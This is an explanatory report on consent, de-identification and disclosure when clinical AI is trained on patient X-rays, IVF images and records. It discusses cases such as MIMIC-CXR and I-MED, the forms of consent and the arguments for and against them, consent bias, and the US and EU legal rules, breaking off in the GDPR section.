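# Consent, privacy and disclosure for clinical AI trained on patient images and records

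## How patient images and records become training data

Clinical artificial intelligence (AI) is software that helps health workers make decisions about patients. It may mark a suspicious shadow on an X-ray or move an urgent scan to the front of a queue. Developers build most of this software from the images and records of earlier patients. Hospitals made those images and records to treat the people in them, but the software is then used in the care of other people. Ethicists, regulators and professional societies have proposed norms for three steps: getting permission to reuse the data, protecting patients' identities, and telling patients when AI is used in their care. All three arise with in vitro fertilisation (IVF), where some clinics use software to rank embryos from photographs.

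The FDA, the US regulator of drugs and medical devices, defines a model in its glossary of AI terms as a mathematical construct that produces a prediction from input data. Training sets the numbers inside the model, called its parameters. A program runs an example, such as an X-ray, through the model, compares the output with the correct answer, and adjusts the parameters so that the next output comes closer. It repeats this over all the examples, which are called the training data, usually many times.

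Training AI on hospital records is a secondary use of them. The European Health Data Space regulation defines primary use as processing health data to provide care to the person the data concern, and secondary use as processing the data for certain purposes other than the one they were first collected for (EU Monitor, *Legal provisions of COM(2022)197*, 2025). The regulation permits secondary use for training algorithms, according to the law firm A&O Shearman in *European Health Data Space Regulation sets requirements for electronic health record systems*.

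### One chest X-ray, from the clinic to the dataset

Suppose a patient who was short of breath came to the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in 2014. A radiographer took a chest X-ray, probably one view from the front and one from the side. A radiologist read the images and dictated a report. The hospital stored the images in its image archive and the report in its electronic health record, where a doctor could find both at the patient's next visit.

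To build the database described in *MIMIC-CXR, a de-identified publicly available database of chest radiographs*, Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2019) searched a hospital's records for everyone who had a chest X-ray in the emergency department between 2011 and 2016. They then extracted all of those patients' chest X-rays and reports from the same years, which gave them 377,110 images from 65,379 people.

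Permission to reuse the data becomes an issue at extraction, because people are no longer handling the file to treat the patient. The Boston hospital's ethics board granted a waiver of consent, and the team used the data without asking any of the patients. The board agreed to this because the project did not affect care and the team removed all protected health information, the American legal term for health data that identify someone. Elsewhere permission may take other forms, such as a signature covering many future studies or a right to object.

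Researchers can then join the image to clinical data about the same patient, such as age, treatment dates, test results and outcome, to make a linked record. *Beyond images*, a study of software that drafts X-ray reports, combined the Boston images with two more databases from the same hospital, which added ethnicity, diagnoses, medication and vital signs. A patient number alone was not enough to match the records, because one person may visit a hospital several times and the researchers needed the vital signs from the same visit as the X-ray. Researchers can also link an image to a later, better test. *Diagnostic accuracy of a commercially available deep-learning algorithm in supine chest radiographs* checked software readings of trauma patients' X-rays against CT scans taken within 24 hours.

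The next task is protecting patients' identities. In Boston, Johnson and colleagues replaced patient and study numbers with random ones. They moved each patient's dates to a fictional period between 2100 and 2200, shifting them all by the same amount to preserve the gaps between visits, which are needed to match vital signs to X-rays. Some X-ray machines print a name or date of birth on the image itself, so the team ran text-recognition software over the images and blacked out any suspect text. A program replaced identifying words in the reports with underscores.

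Checks on a small part of this work turned up few errors. Two reviewers looked at each of 6,900 images and found no identifying text. In 2,238 reports that the team marked up by hand, the program had missed 8 of 9,778 identifying words, none of them a patient's name. The team deleted those eight. But these were only about one per cent of the reports, and if they were typical, some 800 such words would remain in the rest. Partly for this reason, Johnson and colleagues control access. Users must take a course on research with human subjects and sign an agreement not to share the data or attempt re-identification (linking a record back to a person).

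### From the dataset to a product

Training an X-ray tool usually requires a label for every image that gives the correct answer, such as fluid or no fluid around the lung. Radiologists' reports are a common source of labels, according to *Ethics of AI in Radiology* (Geis, Brady and colleagues, 2019), a joint statement by North American and European professional societies. For the Boston images, a program extracted labels from the reports, marking 14 findings as positive, negative or uncertain (*Enhancing diagnostic deep learning via self-supervised pretraining on large-scale, unlabeled non-medical images*). This method is cheap, but any mistake in a report passes into the label. The alternative is to pay experts to look at the images again. For the system in *Deep learning improves physician accuracy in the comprehensive detection of abnormalities*, 17 American radiologists labelled 341,355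 cases by hand and produced 6.2 million labels, about 18 for each case.

Developers then divide the labelled cases. In that project, they used 326,493 cases for training and the remaining 14,862 for tuning, which means comparing a few candidate versions and picking one. They test the final version on data not used in training. If the results satisfy a regulator, the company can sell the tool. The FDA cleared this one. Hospitals receive the trained model and its surrounding software but not the X-rays, although traces of the training data can survive in the model.

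Leeds Teaching Hospitals, an English hospital group that performs over 135,000 chest X-rays a year, has installed a tool of this kind. The software, made by Annalise.ai, flags up to 85 findings within minutes, according to Leeds Teaching Hospitals' *New AI chest X-ray software to speed up diagnosis*. When a new patient has an X-ray there, disclosure of use becomes an issue, meaning whether and how the hospital tells the patient that AI helps read the image. This is a smaller step than asking permission, since a hospital could tell every patient about the software without letting any of them opt out.

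### The two meanings of consent

The tool is very unlikely to have been trained on data from the patient in Leeds. Annalise.ai began as a joint venture between the AI company Harrison.ai and I-MED, Australia's largest chain of imaging clinics. Between April 2020 and January 2022, I-MED gave Annalise.ai fewer than 30 million patient studies (a study is one complete imaging session) and a similar number of reports to develop and train AI. The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner, the national privacy regulator, published these figures in July 2025 in its *Report into preliminary inquiries of I-MED*. I-MED did not tell the patients or ask for their consent. It argued that it didn't need to because it had de-identified the data so thoroughly that they no longer counted as personal information. The Privacy Commissioner, Carly Kind, agreed and closed the case, but said she was not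 endorsing I-MED's practices in general.

The Annalise.ai chest X-ray model was trained on 821,681 images from 284,649 patients in Australia, Europe and the United States, according to Seah, Tang and colleagues (2021) in *Effect of a comprehensive deep-learning model on the accuracy of chest x-ray*. Hospitals use such tools on far more people, most of whom live elsewhere. More than 58 National Health Service (NHS) trusts and health boards use Harrison.ai's tools, which are deployed in 21 countries, according to *From Pilot to National Infrastructure* by Phillips, the company's chief clinical officer. The UK government's *AI to speed up cancer diagnosis for millions of NHS patients* reports that AI tools for chest X-rays from all suppliers had reached more than 4 million patients in England by June 2026, and promises them to every trust by 2029.

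A 2026 review, *Informed Consent in AI-Augmented Dentistry and Dental Research*, recommends that researchers and dentists distinguish between two kinds of consent. Consent to data use is a patient's permission for their own records to help build a tool, while consent to AI in care is a patient's permission for a clinician to use a finished tool on them. If a tool is trained on an Australian's 2021 scan and used on a patient in Leeds, neither person can consent for the other.

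Refusing data use also has a different effect from refusing AI in one's care. A patient who refuses data use keeps their scan out of the training set, and their treatment doesn't change. If they refuse AI in their care, a clinician reads the scan without the software, which has no effect on the training set. Hospitals usually ask about data use before the tool exists, when nobody can say exactly what the data will produce. The question about care comes later and concerns a known product and a particular decision.

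Occasionally, a patient supplies training data and later has a scan that the resulting tool helps to read. This may have happened in Australia, where I-MED's clinics were early users of Annalise.ai's systems, according to *An imaging company gave its patients' X-rays and CT scans*, an article on the University of Melbourne's website. Such patients still have two decisions to make because, as the dental review points out, agreeing to research on their data does not mean agreeing to the clinical use of the resulting tool.

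### Why developers want large linked datasets

More examples generally make a model more accurate, but with diminishing returns. *Pulmonary Hypertension in Association with Lung Disease*, a 2021 review, describes the improvement as logarithmic, meaning that each doubling of the data gives roughly the same gain. Going from 500,000 images to a million helps about as much as going from 5,000 to 10,000, which is why a company that already has hundreds of thousands of X-rays wants millions. Links to other records also help, by providing better answers to train on. A report gives one radiologist's opinion on the day, while a later CT scan or biopsy can show whether that opinion was right. But according to *Transforming a clinical study database into a structured database*, the risk of re-identification grows as a dataset combines more clinical details and image data.

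Developers also want varied data, and refusals and exclusions can reduce that variety. Training reduces the average error over all the examples. Suppose one group of patients supplies 2 per cent of the images and the model starts out equally wrong about everyone. Halving its errors on that group lowers the average by 1 per cent, while halving its errors on everyone else lowers it by 49 per cent. Training will therefore favour the majority wherever the two groups differ in ways that matter to the diagnosis. If the small group is missing, nothing in the process corrects errors on it. The FDA glossary lists the make-up of the training dataset as one source of such bias, along with choices during development and human decisions, so adding more people from a neglected group will not always remove the bias.

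A dataset can exclude patients without anyone intending it. The Boston dataset covers only people who went to one city hospital's emergency department, and a consent form available only in English would exclude patients who can't read it. Testing can exclude patients too. Seah and colleagues tested their model on patients aged 16 and over, so their results don't show how well it works for younger patients.

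### In vitro fertilisation

In IVF, laboratory staff fertilise eggs collected from the ovaries and grow the embryos in an incubator for up to five or six days. Many clinics use time-lapse imaging, in which a camera inside the incubator photographs each embryo every few minutes. A laboratory specialist called an embryologist chooses one embryo to transfer to the uterus, and the clinic may freeze others for later. An embryo-ranking tool is software that scores the embryos from these images to help with the choice. Developers train such tools on images of earlier patients' embryos, linked to treatment records that show, for example, whether a transfer led to a pregnancy. The images become training data in the same way as the chest X-ray, except that one file may concern several people: the woman in treatment, a partner or a donor, and perhaps a child.

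### The interests at stake

Patients have an interest in controlling what others do with their records, even when a reuse does them no harm. *Reclaiming informed consent to train mental health AI with patient data* (Larrauri, Martinez-Martin and Torous, 2026) applies this point to transcripts of therapy sessions. Companies often obtain agreement through terms of service that obscure what they will do with the transcripts, and the paper calls for a separate, explicit opt-in for training. Patients also have a distinct interest in confidentiality. A woman might gladly allow research on her IVF records and still suffer if her employer learned of the treatment.

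Using patient data can also benefit future patients. In the study by Seah and colleagues, 20 radiologists read 2,568 chest X-ray cases with and without the model. Their average area under the curve, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.713 to 0.808 with the model's help. That is a large gain in accuracy, but the researchers used past cases enriched for the test, and better readings do not by themselves show that patients lived longer. The UK government reports an average of 4 days to analyse a scan with AI, compared with 8 days before, but this is harder to interpret because the 8 days apply only to the most complex cases. Geis and colleagues hold that radiologists have a moral duty to use the data they collect for the common good, and an equal duty not to use them in ways that harm patients or discriminate against them.

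Patients' willingness to keep supplying data depends on trust, which seems to depend a good deal on who receives the data. In the group discussions behind *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence*, participants cared more about consent when their information might go to third parties than when their own care team used it. A few wanted to give consent every time, and some assumed that agreeing to treatment already covered AI. The groups were too small to show how common each view is. In the I-MED case, the data went to a separate company, and the regulator learned of the arrangement from press reports in September 2024, more than two years after the last transfer.

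## Forms of consent to the reuse of patient data

Forms of consent range from an ethics board giving permission in place of the patients, as happened in Boston, to researchers asking every patient about every study. The forms in between differ in how much one answer covers, whether silence counts as consent, and who checks what happens to the data afterwards.

### Specific, broad and tiered consent

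Under specific consent, researchers tell the patient about one study, including its purpose, its risks and who will see the records. The patient says yes or no to that study alone, and anyone who later wants the data for something else must ask again. This gives patients a lot of control and works well for a study with 200 volunteers, but a developer who wants 300,000 X-rays from ten years of files would have to trace every patient, some of whom have moved or died.

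The purpose of reuse is also hard to fix in advance, because a team that collects scans to detect fluid around the lung may later want to use them to detect fractures. A vaguer description would let the team avoid asking patients again, but it may reduce trust. Maris, Klopotowska and colleagues (2026), in *The Ethics of Leveraging Routinely Collected Patient Data for AI Development*, reviewed 25 publications and held two workshops with Dutch patients, clinicians and AI developers. They concluded that a clearly defined purpose helps build trust in the reuse of records.

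Broad consent replaces repeated requests for permission with one. Lutomski and Manders (2024), in *From opt-out to opt-in consent for secondary use of medical data*, describe how Radboud University Medical Center, a large Dutch hospital, introduced it in January 2020. The hospital asked each new patient whether it could use their "medical data and residual biomaterial" (leftover blood, urine or tissue) for research. Patients could answer through an online portal before their first visit or at the desk when they arrived. Staff explained that researchers would see only coded data and that the permission did not cover research on embryos. The question mentioned neither AI nor companies. Patients who agree will not usually hear about the studies that follow, so they depend on a committee to judge whether each one falls within the permission.

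The Dutch scheme was cheap, which limited how many patients answered. One employee ran it for the equivalent of one day a week, while some 35 administrative assistants put the question to patients. Only 47 per cent of patients had answered by September 2020, and 73 per cent by June 2023. Each round of reminders raised the response by at least three percentage points, but calls to the hospital's help desk rose from about 50 to 300 the day after one went out. The hospital could not afford to post paper forms to the roughly 15,000 patients who had not answered and did not use the portal.

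Germany has a standard broad consent form that covers clinical and insurance data, biological samples and permission to contact the patient again, but some patients are unable to give consent. In *Broad consent in the emergency department*, staff at four university hospitals approached 1,138 patients and judged 553 (48.6 per cent) capable of consenting. Among 353 patients who could not consent, 35 per cent faced a language barrier and 22 per cent could not understand the details.

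Tiered consent lets patients give permission in parts. A patient might accept university research but refuse companies, or share scans but not blood samples. The German form does this with separate modules. In *Information Mode–Dependent Success Rates of Obtaining German Medical Informatics Initiative–Compliant Broad Consent*, 68 of 151 eligible emergency patients (45 per cent) agreed to at least one module. Another 24 turned down every module or declined to hear about the form, and the researchers recorded no answer from the rest. Explaining the form took about half an hour per patient in one of the three methods compared. At that pace, the Dutch hospital would have needed about 54,000 staff hours for its 101,437 new patients, or roughly 30 people working for a year. *High Patient Willingness to Grant Broad Consent for Real-World Data Use*, a 2026 study of rheumatology patients, warns that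 clinics may not be able to spare the time without payment. With tiered consent, someone also has to sort the records by each patient's answers before every release.

### Dynamic and meta consent

With dynamic consent, patients use an online account to learn about new projects, ask the researchers questions and change their consent choices. They therefore do some of the checking that broad consent leaves to a committee. Withdrawing consent can keep a patient's record out of the next dataset, but removing the record's effect from a model already trained on it is much harder.

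The weak point of dynamic consent is that patients may not read the requests. Yvonne Lui, a radiologist at NYU Langone Health, has spoken of a "fallacy of consent", because people accept online agreements without reading them. *Protecting Patient Privacy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, from the Radiological Society of North America, reports her figures, by which the average person would need 76 days of non-stop reading to get through a year's worth of agreements. Patients who receive a consent request every month may start accepting those unread too. Dynamic consent also needs a working portal. About 85 per cent of patients at one Dutch hospital used the hospital's portal, which Lutomski and Manders say is markedly more than at other Dutch hospitals.

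Meta consent lets people choose in advance how they wish to be asked. Someone might want a separate request for any use of genetic data, one broad question about scans, and no questions about university research. This suits patients' differing views. In the American group discussions behind *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence*, some people thought one broad consent would do and others wanted to decide by type of use. However, the hospital has to run all the other consent systems side by side, and patients have to understand the differences before they can choose. It is unclear how many people would take part. De Man, Wieland-Jorna and colleagues (2023), in *Opt-In and Opt-Out Consent Procedures*, collected 15 studies of consent to the reuse of health records, and none of them used dynamic or meta consent.

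### Opt-out and waiver

Every form so far is opt-in: researchers use the data only if the patient says yes. Under an opt-out, they may use it unless the patient objects. The patient should receive a notice and an easy way to object, and the data holder or a committee checks later uses. An opt-out costs little and loses few records, but it fails when the notice doesn't reach patients. Before 2020 the Dutch hospital ran an opt-out, first with a pamphlet and then with a web page and a button in the portal. According to Lutomski and Manders, an internal check found that about nine in ten patients did not know of the reuse, and fewer than 1 per cent had withdrawn.

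In *A Randomised Controlled Trial of Consent Procedures*, researchers at six hospitals assigned 1,319 patients to one of three consent procedures for research on leftover tissue. The hospitals could use tissue from 60.7 per cent of patients under informed consent, 100 per cent under an opt-out in which staff actively informed patients, and 99.8 per cent under a plain opt-out. About half the patients answered a questionnaire six weeks later. Among them, 71 per cent felt well or very well informed under informed consent, compared with 69 per cent under the opt-out with active information and 31 per cent under the plain opt-out. Patients' sense of being informed therefore seems to have come from the explanation, with signing a form adding little.

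A waiver lets researchers use patient data without the patient's consent. An ethics board decides whether a study may go ahead based on the risk to patients and the difficulty of contacting them, though the legal tests vary by country. Patients usually aren't told. Each new study should have its own review, but once researchers have shared a dataset widely, later checks depend on agreements like the one that users of the Boston data sign. Waivers are cheap and keep almost everyone in the dataset, but patients may later learn from a newspaper how their records were used.

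### Larson's case for not asking

In *Ethics of Using and Sharing Clinical Imaging Data for Artificial Intelligence* (2020), David Larson, a radiologist at Stanford University, and four colleagues argue that hospitals should not need to ask patients for consent to reuse their data. They start from the claim that clinical data have served their primary purpose once the patient has received care. After that, they say, the data should be a form of public good, used to benefit future patients. They hold that nobody really owns the data for secondary use, and reject the usual debate over whether the patient or the hospital does.

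The duty to contribute comes from a 2013 article by Faden and colleagues, who set out seven obligations in health care. The last, as listed in Healthcare Innovation's *At RSNA 2021, a Focus on the Ethics of AI in Radiology*, is to contribute to the common purpose of improving care. This duty presumably rests on reciprocity, since today's patients benefit from what doctors learned by treating earlier ones.

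Under the framework proposed by Larson's group, patients need not consent and could not necessarily opt out, but the people who receive the data take on strict duties, which RSNA's *Researchers Unveil Framework for Sharing Clinical Data in AI Era* (2020) sets out. The hospital must remove identifying details, and recipients must never try to restore them. If a CT scan shows a necklace with the patient's name on it, the recipient must report this and discard the data as directed. Recipients must also identify themselves and accept responsibility for using the data properly. Clinical Research News' *Clinical Data Sharing for AI* (2020) explains that this is why the group describes the release as "wide" and not public. Hospitals may not sell clinical data for profit, especially not to one exclusive buyer. A company may profit from the software it builds but not from the data, and it may fund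 a hospital's research if the money is spent on that research.

The argument depends on the duty and the safeguards, and the opening premise adds little to it. A chest X-ray stays useful for the patient's own care, because a radiologist may compare the next one with it. Even if its purpose ended with treatment, that would not settle who may use it next.

The duty to contribute data is most convincing when the people who supply the data and the people who benefit belong to the same health system. It is weaker in cases like I-MED's, where most of the patients who benefit live in other countries. Helping strangers abroad is good, but it is harder to say that patients owe it to the health system that treated them. Faden's list also includes respect for patients' rights and dignity, and a critic can reply that asking for consent is part of that respect.

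Larson himself says in the RSNA article on patient privacy that one of the safeguards, de-identification, is not fully reliable. Holding recipients to account also requires an accurate record of who has access. In July 2026 NHS England admitted that it had failed to disclose in its paperwork that Palantir staff could see identifiable patient data in the Federated Data Platform, according to Stan (2026), in *NHS England admits it hid Palantir’s access to patient data*. Palantir, a software company, supplies the platform, which the NHS uses to bring its data together. The platform is not an AI training project, but training projects depend on the same kind of paperwork.

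The rule against selling data is the strongest part of the framework, and it forbids sales even when patients have consented to them. A hospital could get every patient's signature and then sell the records to one company, which would keep them from every other researcher. If the form mentioned the sale, a defender of consent would have little to object to, but Larson's group would still forbid it. The rule is hard to enforce, though, because a company that funds a radiology department and receives its scans can always say that it paid for the research. I-MED supplied scans to its own joint venture, so it could gain from the product without selling data.

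### The case against a duty to share

In *Is there a civic duty to support medical AI development* (2022), Sebastian Müller, an ethicist at the University of Bonn, examines three arguments for a duty to share health records, a duty that might override consent.

One argument for a duty to share patient data appeals to the duty to rescue. A person must save someone from serious harm if nobody else is better placed to help and helping doesn't require a comparably serious sacrifice. Some AI tools help in emergencies, so perhaps people must supply the records that train them. Müller replies, following the ethicist Thomas Ploug, that sharing a record does not rescue anybody. A doctor does that, perhaps years later, with a tool. Hospitals may well have a duty to be equipped for emergencies, but citizens could support that by paying taxes or giving blood. This reply seems right, but it doesn't address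 the weaker claim that people should do good when it requires little sacrifice.

One argument for sharing patient data is that the benefits are large and the risks small. Müller discusses an American estimate that puts a person's yearly risk of a health data breach at about 0.02 per cent, against 0.7 per cent for injury in traffic. But the estimate counted only leaks from health care providers. Using US government figures that also cover insurers and other firms, Müller arrives at 6.48 per cent, about nine times the risk of a traffic injury. The relevant risk is the extra risk from one more copy of the data, which neither figure measures, because records leak from hospitals and insurers whether or not the patient has contributed to research. Müller also argues that the probability of a breach, whatever it is, cannot show how bad the breach is for a person who faces blackmail or loses a job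 offer.

The remaining argument, about property, is that public institutions may use health records for the common good, as they use taxes, because they pay to create them. Müller answers that patients help to produce the data with their own bodies, and that the same reasoning would give Google rights over the health data it collects at its own expense. Health data also differ from taxes because a government can repay misused money, but nobody can undo the leak of a diagnosis.

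Müller does not rule out a duty to share data. A project could use data without consent if it made re-identification hard, kept the data secure, used only the data it needed and was unlikely to enable discrimination. It would also have to be open about its work, give every citizen access to the AI and the resulting knowledge without legal or economic barriers, and never reuse the dataset for another purpose without consent. Müller thinks very few projects would meet all these conditions. The access condition alone excludes most commercial software, and the ban on reuse excludes shared research datasets such as the Boston one.

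Another practical objection is that people who feel tricked may stop confiding in their doctors. In 2013 the NHS launched care.data, a plan to copy family doctors' records into a central database for research, planning and commercial use. Patients could opt out, but the NHS did not explain clearly how. According to Müller, a significant number of patients avoided seeking help or withheld information from their doctors, and the NHS paused the scheme after a year of protest.

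A similar plan in 2021 led 1.34 million people in England to register an objection within a month, raising the share of patients on the national opt-out register from 2.77 to 4.97 per cent (Tazare, Henderson and colleagues, 2024, *NHS national data opt-outs*). In 2026 a health minister told MPs that about 60,000 more people had opted out in four months and expressed concern about mistrust of Palantir (Stanciuc, 2026, *Health minister says mistrust of Palantir is pushing NHS patients to opt*). That is only about 0.1 per cent of the population, but a person who opts out because they object to one company also withdraws their records from most university research.

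Müller proposes a civic responsibility instead of a duty. Citizens would debate which AI projects deserve support, and what each person should do would depend on their position. A patient could act responsibly by sharing records with one project and refusing another, and a scientist by declining to work on a wasteful or dangerous one. Müller would use dynamic and meta consent to put this into practice. The proposal is attractive because people are more likely to accept the consequences of rules they helped to make, though it offers much less to people who never join the debate. Müller rightly points out that AI can be biased for many reasons other than refusals, such as wrongly coded diagnoses and badly chosen test data, but leaving patients out of the data can still do harm.

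### What patients say they want

Most people are willing to share their data under certain conditions. *Giving something back*, a review of British and Irish research, includes surveys in which 67.5 per cent of respondents in 2011 and 91 per cent in 2015 expected researchers to ask before using identifiable records. In three surveys, 83.7, 51 and 49.3 per cent of respondents accepted the use of de-identified records without consent.

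Survey answers about the use of patient data depend heavily on how general the question is. Understanding Patient Data's *About the UK Patient Data Sentiment Tracker* (2026) reports a May 2026 survey of 1,279 people aged 16 and over. Asked about their own data, 89 per cent were comfortable with its use, though 49 per cent said it depended on the situation. Support was lower for specific uses, at 45 per cent for research and 35 per cent for developing AI and digital tools. About half supported NHS partnerships with universities and research organisations, compared with 42 per cent for drug companies and 35 per cent for technology companies.

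A concrete and sympathetic purpose may raise support considerably. In *Opinions of the UK general public and stroke survivors*, nearly all of 83 volunteers accepted an opt-out for the use of NHS records to train AI that predicts strokes, provided that the data were used only for research and not sold. This small group does not represent the public, so the gap between this result and the 35 per cent may be due as much to who answered as to what they were asked. Support also varies with the type of data and the patient. In *Advancing artificial intelligence ethics in health and genomics*, a South Korean survey, 72.8 per cent of respondents would share medical records for health AI, and 64.1 per cent would share genetic data. In the 2026 focus groups of *Perspectives on Health Data Sharing Among Patients*, patients with mental illness set stricter conditions for an opt-out than patients with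 physical illness.

People's choices when asked for consent are better evidence than their answers to surveys. At the Dutch hospital, 89.1 per cent of the 74,273 patients who answered the question agreed and almost 11 per cent refused, compared with fewer than 1 per cent who had withdrawn under the earlier opt-out. Lutomski and Manders could not tell whether the people who refused were better informed, had misunderstood the question or were in a hurry.

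The hospital also examined the records of 700 patients who had not answered and tried to phone them. It got a decision from 363, of whom 316 (87 per cent) agreed. Many of the silent patients had missed the question or believed they had already consented. An opt-out therefore matches the wishes of more silent patients than an opt-in does, though it also includes the roughly one in eight who would have refused.

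Some people also think they have opted out when they haven't. In the UK survey, 27 per cent of respondents believed they had, while the official figure for England was 5.62 per cent. Thirty-six per cent of respondents did not know they could opt out.

### Who goes missing

Consent bias arises when the people who agree differ from those who don't. De Man and colleagues found that 84 per cent of people agreed across 13 opt-in studies, and 96.8 per cent stayed in one opt-out study. The gap was far larger in the only randomised comparison, on linking children's vaccination and hospital records in Australia, where 21 per cent took part under opt-in and 95.6 per cent under opt-out. All 120 mothers who replied to the opt-in letter agreed, and the other 444 did not reply.

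The way researchers ask may matter more than the scope of the permission. In the review, the consent rate was 90.1 per cent for broad consent and 79.2 per cent for specific consent. But eight of the ten studies of specific consent asked by post, where only 56.5 per cent of people agreed, and none of the studies of broad consent relied on post alone.

People who do not consent under opt-in are often poorer and less educated than those who do. In the Australian trial, mothers with a university education were 3.4 times as likely to agree as those who had left school by about 16. In a British study of anaemia, the odds of not consenting were 61 per cent higher for patients from deprived areas. Age has no consistent effect across the studies.

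Of the differences between patients who consent and those who do not, how ill they are can matter most for medical AI. In a New Zealand breast cancer register, 13 per cent of the women who did not consent had cancer that had spread, compared with 3 per cent of those who did. If those shares hold for the whole register, leaving out the women who did not consent would remove a tenth of the patients but about a third of those whose cancer had spread. Some of the women who did not consent may never have received the form.

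To illustrate how this changes a dataset, suppose a hospital has 10,000 patients, of whom 1,000 were born abroad. Under opt-in, 74 per cent of the larger group and 46 per cent of the smaller group agree. These were the Dutch hospital's rates for patients born in the Netherlands and for those born in Morocco, Syria or Turkey combined. Under opt-out, suppose 5 per cent of the larger group and 10 per cent of the smaller group object. The last row assumes that 2 per cent of patients have the finding the software should detect.

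| Illustrative figures | All patients | Opt-in | Opt-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger group | 9,000 | 6,660 | 8,550 |
| Smaller group | 1,000 | 460 | 900 |
| Total | 10,000 | 7,120 | 9,450 |
| Smaller group's share | 10% | 6.5% | 9.5% |
| Smaller group's patients with the finding | 20 | 9 | 18 |

Opt-in cuts the dataset by 29 per cent but more than halves the examples from the smaller group. Adding more hospitals with the same mix of patients would restore the total but leave the smaller group's share at 6.5 per cent. To raise that share, staff would have to make a special effort to reach the group, for example with translated materials and phone calls.

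Opt-outs do less damage, but how much less is in dispute. The British campaign group medConfidential argues in *GPDOO numbers* (2026) that opt-outs have no material effect on research. This is nearly right about the size of datasets. Tazare and colleagues considered a hypothetical study with an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real change in the rate of a rare cancer. If 5 per cent of people opted out at random, that chance fell only to 78 per cent.

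People do not opt out at random. By the end of June 2021, the opt-out rate was 6.4 per cent among people in their thirties and 1.4 per cent among children under ten. It ranged from 2.3 per cent in Doncaster to 11.4 per cent in Oldham, with no clear link to deprivation. If people with anxiety and people with a certain cancer were both more likely to opt out, the remaining records could show a false link between the two conditions.

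Some ethicists cite consent bias as a reason to waive consent. *Waiving the consent requirement to mitigate bias in observational precision medicine research* makes that case and also reports the reply of Rothstein and Shoben, who think the bias is overstated and that statistics can correct it. The usual correction gives extra weight to consenting patients from under-represented groups. This works if they differ from the patients who refused only in characteristics the researchers have recorded, such as age and sex. Researchers can seldom check this, because the patients who refused also withheld the records that would show any other differences.

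## When the law allows reuse without consent

No major legal system requires consent for every reuse of a medical record. In the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom, a hospital can often pass the legal tests for giving scans to a developer without asking patients for consent. The most important test is whether the data still identify anyone, because most of the rules do not apply to data that don't.

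### United States: the HIPAA privacy rule

The federal privacy rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) applies to American hospitals, doctors, insurers and the contractors that handle records for them. It usually doesn't cover a software company that only receives data, so patients' protection depends on the conditions a hospital must meet before it releases the data.

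A hospital may always use or share de-identified data for research, according to the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, sets out two ways to de-identify data. The hospital can remove 18 kinds of identifier, including names, record numbers, full-face photographs, dates more precise than a year and most places smaller than a state, provided it has no actual knowledge that the remaining data could identify someone. Alternatively, a statistical expert can determine that the risk of the expected recipient identifying anyone is "very small" and document the analysis.

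A hospital doesn't need patients' permission to remove identifying details from their records, because the Code of Federal Regulations' *Definitions* counts this work among a hospital's ordinary operations. Nobody outside the hospital has to approve the result. HIPAA then doesn't limit what the data can be used for. A company can build a product from the data, keep them for decades or pass them on, unless its contract with the hospital forbids it.

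Some datasets are of little use without dates. A developer who wants to predict how fast a lung nodule grows, for example, needs to know when each scan took place. For such cases HIPAA lets a hospital share a limited data set, which omits 16 kinds of identifier but keeps full dates, ages, towns and postcodes. The hospital may do so only for research, public health or health care operations, and the recipient must sign a data use agreement promising to use the data only as agreed, protect them, report any other use it learns of, hold its agents to the same terms, and never identify or contact the patients. HIPAA does not require an ethics board to approve the arrangement. A hospital that learns of a pattern of serious violations must try to stop them and, if it can't, stop sharing data with the recipient and report the problem to the health secretary.

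A developer that needs data identifying patients more directly usually seeks authorisation, HIPAA's term for a patient's signed permission. An authorisation can cover future research if its description would lead a reasonable person to expect the use, and it need not expire. In practice, this is a form of broad consent.

An ethics board or a separate privacy board can also waive authorisation. It must find that the use poses no more than a minimal risk to privacy, which requires a plan to protect the identifiers, a plan to destroy them as early as possible and written assurances against reuse. It must also find that the researchers could not practicably do the work without the waiver and could not practicably do it without the identifiable information. The last condition is difficult to meet for a company training a model, because training does not require names or record numbers. It is easier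 for the people who build the dataset. The Boston team, for example, had to match X-rays to reports before it could remove the patients' identities.

According to HHS, a hospital may reasonably rely on a researcher's waiver documents without repeating the board's work. It must still limit what it shares to what the purpose requires, and it cannot release whole medical records without a specific justification. HIPAA also has lighter rules for research on patients who have died, for which the researcher need only give certain assurances. This could matter for an archive of chest X-rays that goes back many years.

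Patients can find out about only some of these releases. They can ask a hospital for a list of disclosures over the previous six years, but the list leaves out limited data sets and anything they authorised. For research under a waiver that involves at least 50 records, the hospital may list every study that might have received the patient's information, so a patient could be given dozens of studies without learning which ones used their scan.

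A hospital that trains a model for its own use may not need any of these research routes. HIPAA lets it use identifiable records for health care operations, including quality improvement, as long as obtaining "generalizable knowledge" is not the primary purpose. For example, a hospital could use its own X-rays to build software that shortens its own queue. The same project looks more like research if the main aim is to publish the method or license it to other hospitals. Because the distinction depends on the hospital's intention, the hospital has some room to describe a project in the more convenient way.

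HIPAA also restricts payment for protected health information. Columbia University's *Sale of Protected Health Information (PHI)* explains that a research disclosure does not count as a sale if the payment is a reasonable fee to cover the cost of preparing and sending the data. A hospital that charges more than that for identifiable records needs patients to authorise the sale. De-identified scans are not protected health information, so a hospital can sell them at a profit, which Larson's group would forbid.

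### United States: the Common Rule

Research may also fall under the Common Rule, federal regulations that protect research participants. According to HHS, these and similar FDA regulations apply to most federally funded research and some privately funded research. A company that funds its own study may therefore be outside the Common Rule.

Where the Common Rule does apply, it normally requires review by an ethics board and informed consent. The University of Pittsburgh's *Exempt Criteria 45 CFR 46.104(d)(4)* lists exemptions for secondary research. One covers information that is already public. Another applies if the researchers record the information so that nobody can readily identify the patients, and do not contact or re-identify them. A third, which an advisory committee to HHS calls the HIPAA exemption, covers secondary research that HIPAA already regulates. Researchers therefore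 do not have to satisfy two sets of rules for the same records, but the Common Rule adds little protection for many AI projects.

### European Union: the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, covers anyone who handles personal data, including a company that receives them from a hospital. It does not apply to anonymous data. Pseudonymous data, where the hospital keeps a key that links each code to a patient, remain personal data for the hospital. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a dispute between the European Data Protection Supervisor and the Single Resolution Board, that whether such data are also personal data for the recipient depends on whether the recipient has reasonable means of identifying the people concerned.

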